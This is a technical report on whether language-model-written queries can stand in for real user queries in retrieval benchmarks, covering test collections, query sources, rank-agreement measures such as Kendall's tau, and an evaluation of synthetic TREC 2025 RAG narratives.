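# Using text written by language models in place of real user text in retrieval benchmarks

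## Retrieval benchmarks and the sources of their queries

A retrieval benchmark uses a fixed set of queries to compare search systems, scoring each system on the documents it returns. The queries are the kind people write when they are looking for something, from two-word web searches to long descriptions of a half-remembered film. Large language models now write many of them, because queries from real users are scarce, private or expensive to collect.

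This report uses "query" broadly, to mean any text used to search, whatever its length. Real text means queries that people wrote for their own needs and that researchers later took from search logs or forums. Elicited text means queries that people wrote because researchers asked them to for a study. Synthetic text is written by a language model, called the generator.

### The test collection

Most retrieval benchmarks are test collections. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Alaofi, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes the three parts of a test collection: search topics expressed through queries, a body of documents, and relevance judgements, which are labels recording how well a document answers a query. An experimenter runs the queries through a system and compares the results with the labels. This costs almost nothing once the collection exists, but building one is expensive,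 so research groups share the work through joint exercises such as TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs.

The method makes strong simplifications. By convention, it uses one query for each need, although different people would word the same need differently. It uses one set of labels to represent every user's opinion. The scoring also assumes that the labels cover essentially all the relevant documents, which is rarely true in a large collection.

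### How search systems rank documents

Keyword search usually scores documents with a formula called BM25, which adds up a score for each query word that occurs in a document. A rare word counts for more than a common one, each repetition adds less than the one before, and a long document needs more occurrences than a short one to get the same score. A document that shares no words with the query scores zero, even if it answers the question well.

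Dense search, also called embedding search, compares vectors instead. A neural network turns each document into a vector, a long list of numbers, in advance and does the same to each query when it arrives. The system then returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. A page about automobile repair can therefore match a query about fixing a car. The network learns which texts to place close together from training examples, so it can make mistakes on queries unlike those examples.

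Hybrid search runs both a keyword search and a dense search, then merges the ranked lists. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, scores each document by summing 1/(60 + rank) over the lists. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference ranking made this way for systems that write answers from retrieved documents. The ranking combined the top 1,000 results from a dense model with the top 1,000 from SPLADE-v3, a neural variant of keyword search.

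Reranking adds a slower final stage, in which a larger model reads the query alongside the candidates and reorders them. The TREC 2025 pipeline reranked 1,000 candidates and kept 100. The larger model is too expensive to run on the whole collection. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Overview of the TREC 2023 Deep Learning Track* that nobody would have run GPT-4 over all 138 million passages for each query. Reranking therefore cannot recover a document that the first stage misses.

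### Scores, and the documents nobody judged

Suppose a collection holds two useful documents for a query. An assessor graded document A a 3 and document B a 1 on a scale from 0 to 3. A system returns document X first, then A, then B, and X counts as a 0.

Hit@k is 1 if any relevant document appears in the top k results and 0 if none does, so here Hit@1 is 0 and Hit@3 is 1. Reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the first relevant document, which gives 1/2. Averaged over all queries it becomes mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. The third measure, nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), uses the grades. It divides each grade by log₂(rank + 1), adds up the results, and divides the sum by what the best possible order would have earned:

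- this system: 0/log₂2 + 3/log₂3 + 1/log₂4 ≈ 0 + 1.89 + 0.50 = 2.39
- best order (A, then B): 3/log₂2 + 1/log₂3 ≈ 3 + 0.63 = 3.63
- nDCG@3 ≈ 2.39 / 3.63 ≈ 0.66

Retrieval benchmarks depend on relevance labels, but no team of assessors can read millions of documents. The usual solution is pooling, an idea that Alaofi and colleagues trace to Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen. The organisers merge the top few results from every participating system, and assessors label only that pool. The 2023 Deep Learning track pooled the top ten results from 35 submitted rankings, which produced labels for about 272 of the 138 million passages per query.

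Scoring usually treats every document outside the pool as irrelevant. Document X, for example, could have received its 0 only because no earlier system had retrieved it. If an assessor had read it and given it a 3, the system's order would have been perfect and its nDCG would have been 1.00. The risk of scoring a system too low is greatest for new kinds of system, which tend to find documents that the older systems used to build the pool did not.

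Known-item search avoids the need to label documents for relevance, because the user wants one particular document they have seen before, and that document is the only right answer. The drawback is that any other document that would have satisfied the same query counts as a miss.

### Where human queries come from

Search logs are the most direct record of what people type. MS MARCO, a dataset behind much of current retrieval research, began as a million queries to Microsoft's Bing, but these were far from a random sample. According to Craswell and colleagues, its builders removed adult, offensive and non-English queries, then kept only the 10–20% of English ones that, according to a classifier, a short passage might answer. This step was meant to exclude queries from people looking for a known site ([youtube]), a longer answer ([beef wellington recipe]) or something to buy ([buy xbox live]).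 TREC's assessors then filtered the queries again. In 2023 they received 147 held-out queries from the same pipeline and kept 51, rejecting the others for reasons that included unclear wording and too few or too many relevant documents. A log also records only the words of a query, so the assessor has to guess what the person wanted.

The long queries come from forums. On Reddit's r/tipofmytongue and the site I Remember This Movie, people post tip-of-the-tongue requests, describing something they know but cannot name, and other readers suggest answers. He, Kim and colleagues (2025) complain in *Tip of the Tongue Query Elicitation for Simulated Evaluation* that the collections built from these sites lean heavily towards films and books. This is true even of the TOMT-KIS dataset, which has 1.28 million Reddit requests, only 47% of them with an identified answer. When He and colleagues searched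 it for landmarks to match their own set, they found only one, Fort Ticonderoga.

Forum posts are also written for an audience of strangers whose help the poster wants, sometimes after a search engine has failed. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) quotes a post from someone looking for the film *Another Fine Mess* who signs off with thanks and regards, which few people do in a search box.

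Researchers can also ask people to write queries. Typically, a crowd worker reads a backstory, a few sentences that describe a situation, and types what they would search for. *Validating Search Query Simulations* (Kruff, Bernard and Schaer, 2026) analyses four collections, including UQV100, which has 100 topics with a backstory each. The great advantage of this design over a log is that the need behind each query is known. But the worker does not have that need, and the wording of the backstory influences the query. The topics are also limited to those the researchers thought of.

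Prompting writers with pictures avoids giving them words to reuse. A study by He and colleagues showed seven contracted participants film stills, landmarks and photographs of people. If a participant recognised the subject but could not name it, the screen asked for a description, with a progress bar that turned green at 300 characters. It then displayed the subject's Wikipedia page for confirmation. One participant wrote of Vessel, a climbable structure in New York, that "you can walk from the bottom around and around to the top".

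Only 584 confirmed queries came from 14,933 showings. The sample is also skewed. The images came from the most-viewed fifth of the eligible Wikipedia pages, the participants lived in the United States, and 349 of the 584 queries were about people. He and colleagues also found more opinion in the film descriptions than in forum posts, perhaps because nobody was expecting a reply.

### Why search logs stay closed

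Search companies hold enormous numbers of queries but publish very few, which He and colleagues attribute to privacy and commercial confidentiality. A well-known precedent for the privacy concern is the internet company AOL's 2006 release of three months of searches on its research site. In a complaint to US regulators, the World Privacy Forum (2006) counted 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts, each identified by a number.

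The numbers that replaced usernames in AOL's search logs did very little to hide who the users were. *The New York Times* traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. According to the passage reproduced in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (Schneier, 2006), the clues included searches for landscapers in her town, for several people named Arnold and for homes sold in a local subdivision. It took a sequence of queries to identify her, and researchers need the same kind of sequence to see how someone rewords a failed search. Adar (2007), in *User 4XXXXX9*, called such releases a significant liability but acknowledged that academic work on search suffers greatly without them.

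In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share anonymised ranking, query, click and view data with rival search engines from January 2027 (Davison, 2026, *Europe requires Google to share data*). Academic benchmark builders are not the intended recipients, and filtering would make the data unrepresentative anyway. Rijo (2026), in *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*, reports that the filters remove searches containing words used by fewer than 50 people, and that a record passes only if 1,000 signed-in users share the same region, device and language. The filtered data would keep common searches but lose much of the unusual, specific wording on which search systems most need testing.

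Google still thinks the protection is too weak, and it appealed in September 2026. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes its objection to sharing private search history "without sufficient anonymization". The same measures may not be enough for research releases. Talus (2026), writing to the Commission in May as chair of the European Data Protection Board, cautioned that they might not achieve anonymisation where the legal or practical circumstances differ.

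### Manufactured queries before language models

Researchers were manufacturing queries well before language models could write convincing ones. Azzopardi and de Rijke (2006), in *Automatic Construction of Known-Item Finding Test Beds*, started from a user who wants to find a document again and half remembers what was in it. Their program picks a document d at random, picks a query length k, and draws k words one at a time. The probability of drawing the word t is

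p(t|θ_d) = (1 − λ) · p(t|d) + λ · p(t)

Here p(t|d) is the probability that the user recalls t from the document, p(t) is a background probability independent of the document, and λ represents forgetting. When λ = 0, every word comes from the document, and when λ = 1, the user knows only that the document exists. The program stores each query with the document it came from, which is by definition the right answer, so nobody has to judge relevance.

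They tried three versions of p(t|d) on some 170,000 emails, all with λ = 0. One favoured words frequent in the document, another favoured words that set the document apart, and the last gave every word in it an equal chance. The queries could be strange, such as [fit taxonomy sucess targtyp Len Bullard], which was built from distinctive words. The experiment compared the scores of three retrieval models on these queries and on real ones. On real queries the models had mean reciprocal ranks of 0.47, 0.55 and 0.63. The equal-chance queries gave 0.28, 0.31 and 0.37, which are much lower but keep the models in the same order. The distinctive-word queries gave 0.72, 0.67 and 0.74, which are too high and reverse the order of the first two models.

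A larger trial followed in a shared evaluation of multilingual web search. In *Overview of WebCLEF 2006*, Balog, Azzopardi and colleagues combined 1,620 automatically generated queries with 320 written by people. They drew about a tenth of the words in the automatic queries from the whole collection to imitate faulty memory. No team found the target page in its top 50 results for 803 of the automatic queries, compared with only 17 of the manual ones.

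Even after the organisers dropped all of these, the two leading teams changed places between manual and automatic queries. The Hummingbird team's best run led the University of Amsterdam's by 0.51 to 0.44 in mean reciprocal rank on manual queries, but trailed it by 0.14 to 0.31 on automatic ones. Differences in language may explain some of this, since the automatic queries covered all 27 web domains in the collection and the manual ones only 11 languages. Balog and colleagues concluded that automatic queries were an attractive alternative where manual ones were not readily available. Their results support using automatic queries to separate strong systems from weak ones, but give less support for using them to decide which system is best.

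Azzopardi, de Rijke and Balog (2007), in *Building simulated queries for known-item topics*, acknowledged that earlier simulated queries had performed differently from real ones. Working with six European languages, they changed how their program selected documents and words, and showed that it could then produce queries comparable to real ones.

### Three ways a language model writes a query

The most direct successor to this work gives the language model the target document and asks for a query. For the 2023 Deep Learning track, Craswell and colleagues sampled 1,000 passages at random, had GPT-4 rate each on whether it made sense on its own, and discarded those that scored under 50 out of 100. For each remaining passage, GPT-4 then wrote a query that a user looking for it might issue. The researchers prompted it to consider whether the passage fully answered the query, and whether the query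 sought information that only this passage could supply, as few real searches would.

Generated tip-of-the-tongue requests must also conceal the answer. In the TREC 2025 version, the generator receives the name of the thing and a summary of its Wikipedia page. The prompt tells it to pretend it has forgotten the name, forbids it to use the name, and suggests including one or two plausible mistakes.

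A language model can instead write queries from a description of an information need, without seeing any document. Kruff and colleagues use one such set, in which GPT-3.5 wrote alternative queries for the UQV100 topics. TREC topics can also supply the description, since they traditionally state a need in a short title, a description and a longer narrative of what counts as relevant. If the description comes from an existing collection, researchers can reuse that collection's relevance judgements, though these cover only documents that earlier systems found.

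A language model can also write the description. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) reports that a model can reconstruct a title and description close to TREC's originals from a single query. The narrative is harder to reconstruct, and the results are best when the model is also given relevant and non-relevant documents.

The remaining method combines real short queries into a long one. In *Automating Generation of Long-Form Queries*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2026) pooled queries from earlier TREC and MS MARCO sets and used software to group similar ones into clusters of at least four. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each turned a cluster into two or three first-person sentences, then rewrote the other's version. A person chose the best of the four results. This method produced the 105 test queries of the TREC 2025 RAG track, and assessors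 had to label documents afresh for them.

The weak point is the cluster of queries, which the prompt presents as one user's search session although it is not. The prompt even includes a proposal to "include some additional topic outside the questions". In the published example, the queries include one about nation building, one about the meaning of "grassroots organization" and one about what "community" means in science. These queries have a word in common more than a purpose, so the generator has to supply the purpose.

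Dense retrieval also has a smaller lead over BM25 on long queries of this kind. On the short queries of the 2024 track, Upadhyay and colleagues measured an nDCG@10 of 0.34 for BM25 and 0.60 for a dense model. On the longer queries of the 2025 set, the figures were 0.36 and 0.53. The topics also changed, so the difference in wording may not explain all of the narrowing.

The queries a language model writes depend heavily on what it starts from. In an invented example, a cyclist's disc brakes have begun to squeal, and the collection contains a repair page that would help.

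| Starting point | What the generator sees | A query it might write |
|---|---|---|
| Target document | "Oil or road film on the rotor makes the pads vibrate. Wipe the rotor with isopropyl alcohol, sand the pads lightly, then re-bed them with twenty firm stops." | how to remove road film from disc brake rotor and re-bed pads |
| Description of a need | "Your bike has started making a loud noise when you brake, and it is worse on wet mornings. You would like to fix it yourself before Monday." | bike brakes loud noise when wet how to fix |
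| Cluster of real short queries | [squeaky bike brakes], [disc brake noise rain], [do brake pads wear faster in winter], [bike brake service cost] | I'm trying to find out why my disc brakes squeal in the rain and whether pads wear faster in winter. I'd also like to know what a brake service costs. |

The first query uses the terms "road film" and "re-bedding", which a cyclist with noisy brakes has probably never met. BM25 would find the page at once because the query's words came from that page. A beginner could plausibly have written the second query, but "loud noise" comes from whoever wrote the description, and the cyclist might well have typed "squeal". All the vocabulary in the last query is real, but the four searches behind it may have come from four different people, and perhaps none of them wanted to know all three things.

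## What it means for synthetic text to stand in for real text

Whether any of the cyclist's queries could replace a real one depends on what someone wants to learn from it. A researcher who reports that synthetic queries work might mean any of five things:

- Passing for human: a reader who sees one query cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it.
- Matching distribution: the synthetic set as a whole contains the same mix of wording and needs as the real set.
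- Ranking agreement: both sets put the same search systems in the same order.
- Score agreement: both sets give each system the same score, within a stated tolerance.
- Same choice: someone who picks a system using synthetic queries picks the one that real queries would have led them to.

Each claim needs its own evidence, as some small invented cases show.

### How the claims come apart

Suppose 100 cyclists search for help with noisy brakes, and 70 of them type "squeal" while 30 type "noise". A generator then writes 100 fluent queries that all use "noise". The repair page uses the word "squeal", so keyword search finds it only for queries containing that word, while a dense system finds it for 60% of queries whichever word they use. Keyword search therefore beats the dense system by 0.70 to 0.60 on the real queries but loses by 0 to 0.60 on the synthetic ones. Each synthetic query could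 pass for human, but together they misrepresent how often cyclists use each word, so the benchmark gives keyword search the wrong score, ranks the two systems in the wrong order and leads to choosing the worse one.

Unrealistic text can also give the same benchmark results as real text. Shuffling the words in each real query produces text that nobody would mistake for something a user wrote, such as [wet brakes why squeal my]. But BM25 ignores word order, so shuffling doesn't change the scores or ranking of systems that rely on it alone.

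Matching the distribution of real queries helps only if researchers measure the right properties. Suppose half the real queries are about brakes and half about gears, and half use workshop terms and half everyday words. A synthetic set can match both proportions but pair topics and wording differently. Suppose also that real users ask about brakes in everyday words and gears in workshop terms, while the brake page uses workshop terms and the gear page everyday words. Keyword search then scores zero on the real queries but gets a perfect score on a synthetic set with the opposite pairing. A dense system that scores 0.5 on both sets beats keyword search on the real queries but loses to it on the synthetic ones.

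Synthetic text can rank systems in the same order as real text and still give badly wrong scores. Adding 0.3 to scores of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 preserves their order, but a manager who requires 0.60 before launch would now approve all three systems instead of none. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) reports a milder version of this, in which scores tended to be higher on synthetic queries but the system order held up moderately well or better. The size of the gap between two systems can matter as much as its direction. A buyer who will pay for the better system only if it scores at least 0.05 higher would buy it based on a synthetic gap of 0.12, but not based on a real gap of 0.02.

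If systems scored exactly the same on synthetic queries as on real ones, their ranking would also be the same, but nobody gets exact agreement. If two systems score 0.50 and 0.49 on real queries and 0.49 and 0.50 on synthetic ones, each score changes by only 0.01, but the ranking reverses.

Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, make a similar distinction for simulated users of conversational search systems. In their example, two systems have real scores of 0.1 and 0.2. One simulated user gives them 0.05 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.15 and 0.25. Both preserve the order, but the second is more useful because its scores are closer to the real ones. They therefore require the difference between real and simulated scores to stay below a tolerance ε, which depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

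They also tested whether the simulated users that behave most like real ones predict scores best, and often they did not. For one of the five conversational systems, the simulated user that least resembled the real users, on both measures of behaviour, predicted the success rate exactly. The evidence is limited, since each comparison involved only four simulated users and they judged which conversations had succeeded using a formula with admittedly arbitrary weights. But it is enough to show that, outside invented examples, a more realistic simulated user can predict scores less accurately.

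Benchmark builders usually settle for ranking agreement. *NormasTCU* (2026), which presents a Brazilian Portuguese test collection, argues that consistent ranking matters more than agreement in raw scores, and *STCALIR* (2026) takes the same view of a collection for Algerian legal search. Ranking agreement is a reasonable standard for a leaderboard, but it is not enough for a library that wants to know whether its search tool works well enough to release, or whether a better one is worth the price.

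### Kendall's tau

The standard measure of ranking agreement is Kendall's tau. It looks at every possible pair of systems and checks whether the two query sets put that pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

A set of n systems has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical, 0 when they differ on half the pairs, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

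If real queries rank five systems A, B, C, D, E and synthetic queries rank them B, A, C, D, E, nine of the ten pairs keep their order and one is reversed, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Tau is also 0.8 if the synthetic order is A, B, C, E, D, but only the first swap changes which system ranks best, so only that swap would matter to someone choosing a system.

When there are no ties, (1 − τ)/2 is the share of pairs that the two sets order differently, which is 0.1 in both cases. Urbano and Marrero (2016), in *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation*, interpret this share as the probability that the two rankings disagree about a randomly chosen pair of systems. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, instead reports the share of pairs ordered alike, because it is easier to interpret. An 80% share is equivalent to a tau of 0.6, though it can suggest stronger agreement.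 Ties complicate the conversion. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses tau-b, a variant that adjusts the denominator for tied pairs.

Many researchers treat a tau of 0.9 as the pass mark. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) attributes this threshold to a study that Ellen Voorhees published in 2000, in which tau ranged from 0.841 to 0.996 and averaged 0.938. Voorhees compared relevance labels from different people and kept the queries fixed, so her threshold does not measure how well two sets of queries should agree. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) still cites it as sufficient for "functional equivalence" between rankings. How strict the threshold is also depends on the number of systems. With five systems, tau moves in steps of 0.2, so only identical rankings pass, while with twenty, up to nine of the 190 pairs can be in the wrong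 order.

### Measures that look at the top, or at the gaps

Top-weighted measures penalise a mistake more when it involves the leading systems. One of them, τ_AP, takes each system from second place down in the synthetic ranking and calculates the share of systems above it that the real ranking places below it. It then subtracts twice the average share from 1. If the top two of five systems, A and B, have swapped, the only system above A is misplaced, so the shares are 1, 0, 0 and 0 and τ_AP is 0.5.

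*Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) recommends rank-biased overlap over tau when the top of the ranking matters most. Rank-biased overlap measures the proportion of items that two rankings share in their top one, top two, top three and so on, then averages these proportions, with less weight at greater depths. A parameter p controls how fast the weights shrink. At p = 0.7, the top position alone carries 30% of the weight.

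| Order on synthetic queries (real order A, B, C, D, E) | Kendall's tau | τ_AP | Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D, E | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| A, B, C, E, D | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The choice of measure can change the conclusion on real data. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2024) compared system rankings based on human relevance labels with rankings based on GPT-4's. For the systems in TREC's 2020 Deep Learning track, scored by nDCG, tau was 0.90, τ_AP was 0.84 and rank-biased overlap was only 0.54. For 2021, tau was slightly lower (0.87), but rank-biased overlap was 0.97. GPT-4's labels were a better guide to the best system in 2021, despite the lower tau.

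Pearson's r measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Unlike tau, it uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, but one outlying system can dominate it. Suppose five systems score 0.60, 0.59, 0.58, 0.57 and 0.10 on real queries, and 0.57, 0.58, 0.59, 0.60 and 0.10 on synthetic ones. Pearson's r is 0.99 because the last system scores far below the others in both sets, while tau is −0.2 because the other four are in reverse order. A high r also doesn't show that the scores themselves match, since r is exactly 1 if every synthetic score is the real score plus 0.3, or half the real score. The difference between each system's two scores tests this directly.

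None of these measures shows whether a difference between systems is larger than chance would produce. *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023) therefore uses measures that combine the direction of a difference with its statistical significance. Otero and colleagues found that, among pairs of systems that did not differ significantly under human labels, 36–67% differed significantly on nDCG under GPT-4's labels, even with equal numbers of queries. A buyer relying on GPT-4's labels could have paid extra for an improvement that the human labels did not support.

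### Weak systems make agreement look better

Adding bad systems to the comparison can easily raise tau. If synthetic queries exactly reverse the real order of the best five systems, tau among those five is −1. If the comparison also includes sixteen much weaker systems, which both query sets rank below the five and in the same order, only ten of the 210 pairs are in the wrong order and tau is 0.905. This passes the usual threshold, even though the synthetic queries rank the worst of the top five systems first.

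Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, found a less extreme version of this in the TREC 2024 RAG track, again comparing human and model relevance labels. Tau was 0.89 over all 75 systems, 0.84 without the bottom 15, and 0.51 among the top 20, so the two sets of labels ordered about 24% of the pairs in that top group differently. The system that came first under the model's labels was fifth under the human ones. The overall tau doesn't show this disagreement among the top systems, though some of it may be noise because people had judged only 27 queries.

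*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that high correlation is generally easier to achieve with a larger and more varied set of systems. Dropping the bottom quarter of systems, which Urbano and Marrero describe as common practice, helps a little. In the invented case above, it would remove five of the sixteen weak systems and leave tau at 0.83, with the top five still in reverse order. Reporting tau separately for the leading systems is much more informative.

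Adding systems to a comparison can raise or lower tau. It rises when the added systems are so poor that any query set would rank them last. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) describes the opposite problem, in which two rankings agree almost perfectly on the top items but tau is low because the rest are in slightly different orders.

### Why real queries do not agree perfectly with each other

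Two sets of real queries might produce system rankings that correlate no better than a tau of 0.75, so a tau of 0.75 between synthetic and real queries doesn't necessarily mean the synthetic queries have failed. Each set is a sample, and a system's average score depends on which queries are in it. Suppose one system is truly better than another by 0.02, and the difference between them varies from query to query with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 40 queries, the standard error of the average difference is 0.3/√40 ≈ 0.047, more than twice the true difference. The worse system will come out ahead about a third of the time, and two independent sets of 40 real queries will rank the two systems differently about 45% of the time.

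A fair test therefore compares the agreement between synthetic and real queries with the agreement between two sets of real queries. Chen and Sakai (2023), in *A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics*, describe the usual way to measure the latter. They split a real query set in half at random, rank the systems on each half, compute tau between the two rankings and repeat the process 1,000 times. For a set of 80 queries and 39 submitted rankings, the average tau was 0.763 on DCG@10, a relative of nDCG. For the 43 queries of TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, it was 0.644. Both averages are below the 0.9 threshold, even though all the queries were real.

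*GenTREC* (2025) used real TREC topics but had ChatGPT write the documents. It tested ten search systems on the result and on several real topic sets that share one document collection. On mean average precision, which rewards a system for ranking all the relevant documents early, the system rankings from TREC-6, TREC-7 and TREC-8 agreed with each other at taus of 0.60 to 0.78. GenTREC's ranking agreed with them just as well, at 0.69 to 0.82. On precision at 10, the share of the first ten results that are relevant, the real sets agreed with each other at 0.75 to 0.89, but GenTREC agreed with them at only 0.23 to 0.32. Every system scored above 0.8 on GenTREC by that measure, which left little room to tell them apart. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, GenTREC would have failed on both measures, which would have hidden how much better it did on mean average precision.

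A fair comparison needs query sets of the same size. Two halves of 40 queries agree less well than two full sets of 80 would, so the agreement between halves is too low a ceiling for a comparison of larger sets. A very large synthetic set has little sampling noise, so it could agree with one half of the real queries better than the other half does. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which examines benchmarks for language models, handles this sensibly by drawing two equal-sized samples from the original benchmark and reporting their tau beside the one under test.

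Adding queries increases the agreement we can expect between two benchmarks, but less so when some of the systems being compared perform almost equally well. According to a derivation in *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables, the expected disagreement between two independent benchmarks eventually shrinks exponentially as they grow, at a rate set by the two systems that are hardest to tell apart.

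Leaving out the ceiling can also lead researchers to attribute disagreement to the wrong cause. Otero and colleagues compared human labels on one set of queries with GPT-4 labels on an entirely different set. Some of the disagreement they found must come from the change of queries and would have appeared even if people had labelled both sets.

### Comparing two distributions

Tests of a matching distribution need a number for how far apart two sets of queries are. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. If P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of real and synthetic queries in category x, and M(x) is the average of those shares, then

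JSD = ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/M(x)]

Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If half of the real queries use "squeal" and half use "noise", while all the synthetic ones use "noise", the words' average shares across the two sets are 0.25 and 0.75, and the divergence is about 0.31.

Earth Mover's Distance treats the distributions as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. Because it accounts for distance, it suits ordered quantities such as length better than Jensen–Shannon divergence does. Suppose every real query has three words, one generator always writes four words, and another always writes thirty. Jensen–Shannon divergence is 1 for both generators, because neither ever writes a three-word query. Earth Mover's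 Distance is 1 word for the first and 27 for the second. For categories without a natural order, such as topics, the result depends on how far apart the researcher decides they are.

Sampling also affects these measures. Two random halves of a real query set rarely contain the same words in the same proportions, so the distance between them is normally above zero. A synthetic set's distance from real queries should be compared with the distance between those halves.

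### A taxonomy of validation measures

Kruff and colleagues published a taxonomy of these approaches in January 2026, based on 24 papers that had tested simulated queries. One of its two main branches, indistinguishability, covers resemblance to real queries, including wording, structure and the verdicts of human judges. The other, performance approximation, covers the scores, the ranking of systems and the overlap between results when the queries are run through search systems.

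They then computed many of these measures on four datasets to see which ones duplicate each other. The familiar retrieval scores, such as nDCG, precision and reciprocal rank, largely duplicated each other, with an average Pearson correlation of 0.77, so reporting five of them does not provide five independent pieces of evidence. Measures of similarity between queries correlated at only 0.47 with one another and at 0.41 with measures of overlap between results, so these add information that the retrieval scores lack.

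Kruff and colleagues advise combining measures from both branches, preferably query similarity with a traditional retrieval score, and adding result overlap because it captures a different aspect of performance. Whether to emphasise shared words or shared meaning depends on the task. The available data also limits the choice of measures, since scores such as nDCG need relevance judgements, whereas result overlap needs only a working search system. The taxonomy leaves out measures that were very domain-specific or that only one paper had used, so it omits Earth Mover's Distance, which He and colleagues had used on tip-of-the-tongue requests.

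The advice is sound but limited, because the analysis compared one simulated query with one real query at a time. It shows which measures overlap, but not which best predicts whether a buyer will choose the right system. Similarity scores need particular care. The shuffled brake query gets a perfect score for word overlap because it shares every word with the original. A set of reasonable paraphrases could score poorly and still rank every system correctly. The performance branch also covers both ranking agreement and score agreement, so a paper that claims success there still has to specify which it tested.

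## Whether synthetic text reads like a user's

Upadhyay and colleagues tested whether the 105 synthetic queries of the TREC 2025 RAG track, which TREC calls narratives, could pass as human-written. They say the organisers generated the queries because ones in this style were not readily available and were cumbersome to write by hand.

### How the narratives were made

The researchers built each narrative from a cluster of similar short queries. They used a permissive clustering setting that left out fewer queries but probably also produced loose clusters, such as the one around the word "community".

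GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote drafts from a prompt that included suggested openings, such as "I'm trying to understand", and an instruction to cover the main goal of the entire list. The models then rephrased each other's drafts to even out their writing habits, and a person chose one of the four versions based on coherence, interpretability and clarity. GPT-5's choices matched those of the human selectors about 65% of the time.

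This process makes the text tidier than its sources. In the track's running example, one original query was "Are professional athletes overpaid?", but the narrative describes an interest in "athlete compensation". This omits the user's suspicion and the word "overpaid", which a keyword search would have used. Choosing the most coherent version also removes the muddled requests that some people send. The human relevance labels narrow the set further, since they cover only the 22 of the 105 narratives that NIST's assessors preferred.

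### Comparison with human narratives

Upadhyay and colleagues compared 25 synthetic narratives with 25 human-written ones from ciQA, a 2006 TREC task on complex questions. In the table, Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Concepts are names and noun phrases, and connectors are conjunctions and linking punctuation.

| Feature | Human, 2006 | Synthetic, 2025 | Cohen's d | p |
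|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.52 | <0.01 |
| Words per sentence | 22.2 | 20.6 | −0.32 | 0.41 |
| Clauses per sentence | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Concepts per sentence | 7.7 | 6.8 | −0.39 | 0.24 |
| Connectors per sentence | 2.2 | 4.7 | 1.79 | <0.01 |
| Reading grade | 13.3 | 14.6 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The difference in sentence count is unsurprising, because the prompt called for two or three sentences and the 2006 narratives usually have one or two. The difference in connectors is harder to explain, because the prompt included a warning against using too many. Rephrasing didn't fix this either. Before rephrasing, Gemini's drafts averaged 3.4 connectors per sentence and GPT-4.1's averaged 5.7, so the final narratives were further from the human figure than Gemini's drafts.

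Counting per sentence also makes the two groups look more alike than they are. A search system receives the whole narrative, and multiplying the averages gives roughly 46 words and ten connectors for a synthetic narrative, against 34 words and three for a human one.

The four features without a significant difference may still differ between the groups. With 25 texts in each group, a standard test would detect a true difference of d = 0.4 less than a third of the time. The observed differences in concepts and reading grade are about that size.

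The bigger problem is the human reference text. Dang, Lin and Kelly report in *Overview of the TREC 2006 Question Answering Track* that NIST assessors developed the 30 topics by filling in each of five fixed templates six times. One template is for questions about what evidence there is for the transport of some goods from one place to another. The assessor then elaborated on the question in the voice of an intelligence-style "analyst". In the example from TREC's guidelines, the analyst wants to know about efforts to stop "narco traffickers" using Bonaire as a transit point. These texts were elicited and follow a formal house style, so even a perfect match with them would be little evidence that synthetic text reads like an ordinary user's.

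### The recognition test

Three people read 50 narratives, half written by humans and half synthetic, and labelled each as human, automated or "not sure". Each narrative's final label was the one that most of them chose.

| | Judged human | Judged automated | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 human narratives | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| 25 synthetic narratives | 11 | 12 | 2 |

The judges took 76% of the human narratives for human, but only 44% of the synthetic ones. If they had been unable to tell the two kinds apart, the percentages should have been about the same. Upadhyay and colleagues, however, emphasise the 44% and describe it as evidence that the two kinds are often indistinguishable.

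The researchers' chi-squared test on the full table gives p = 0.07, which they read as no significant difference. A simpler comparison of how many texts passed for human, 19 real and 11 synthetic, gives p ≈ 0.04 on Fisher's exact test. With only 25 synthetic texts, their true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 63%. These results don't settle whether the judges could tell the difference, though they slightly favor the view that they could.

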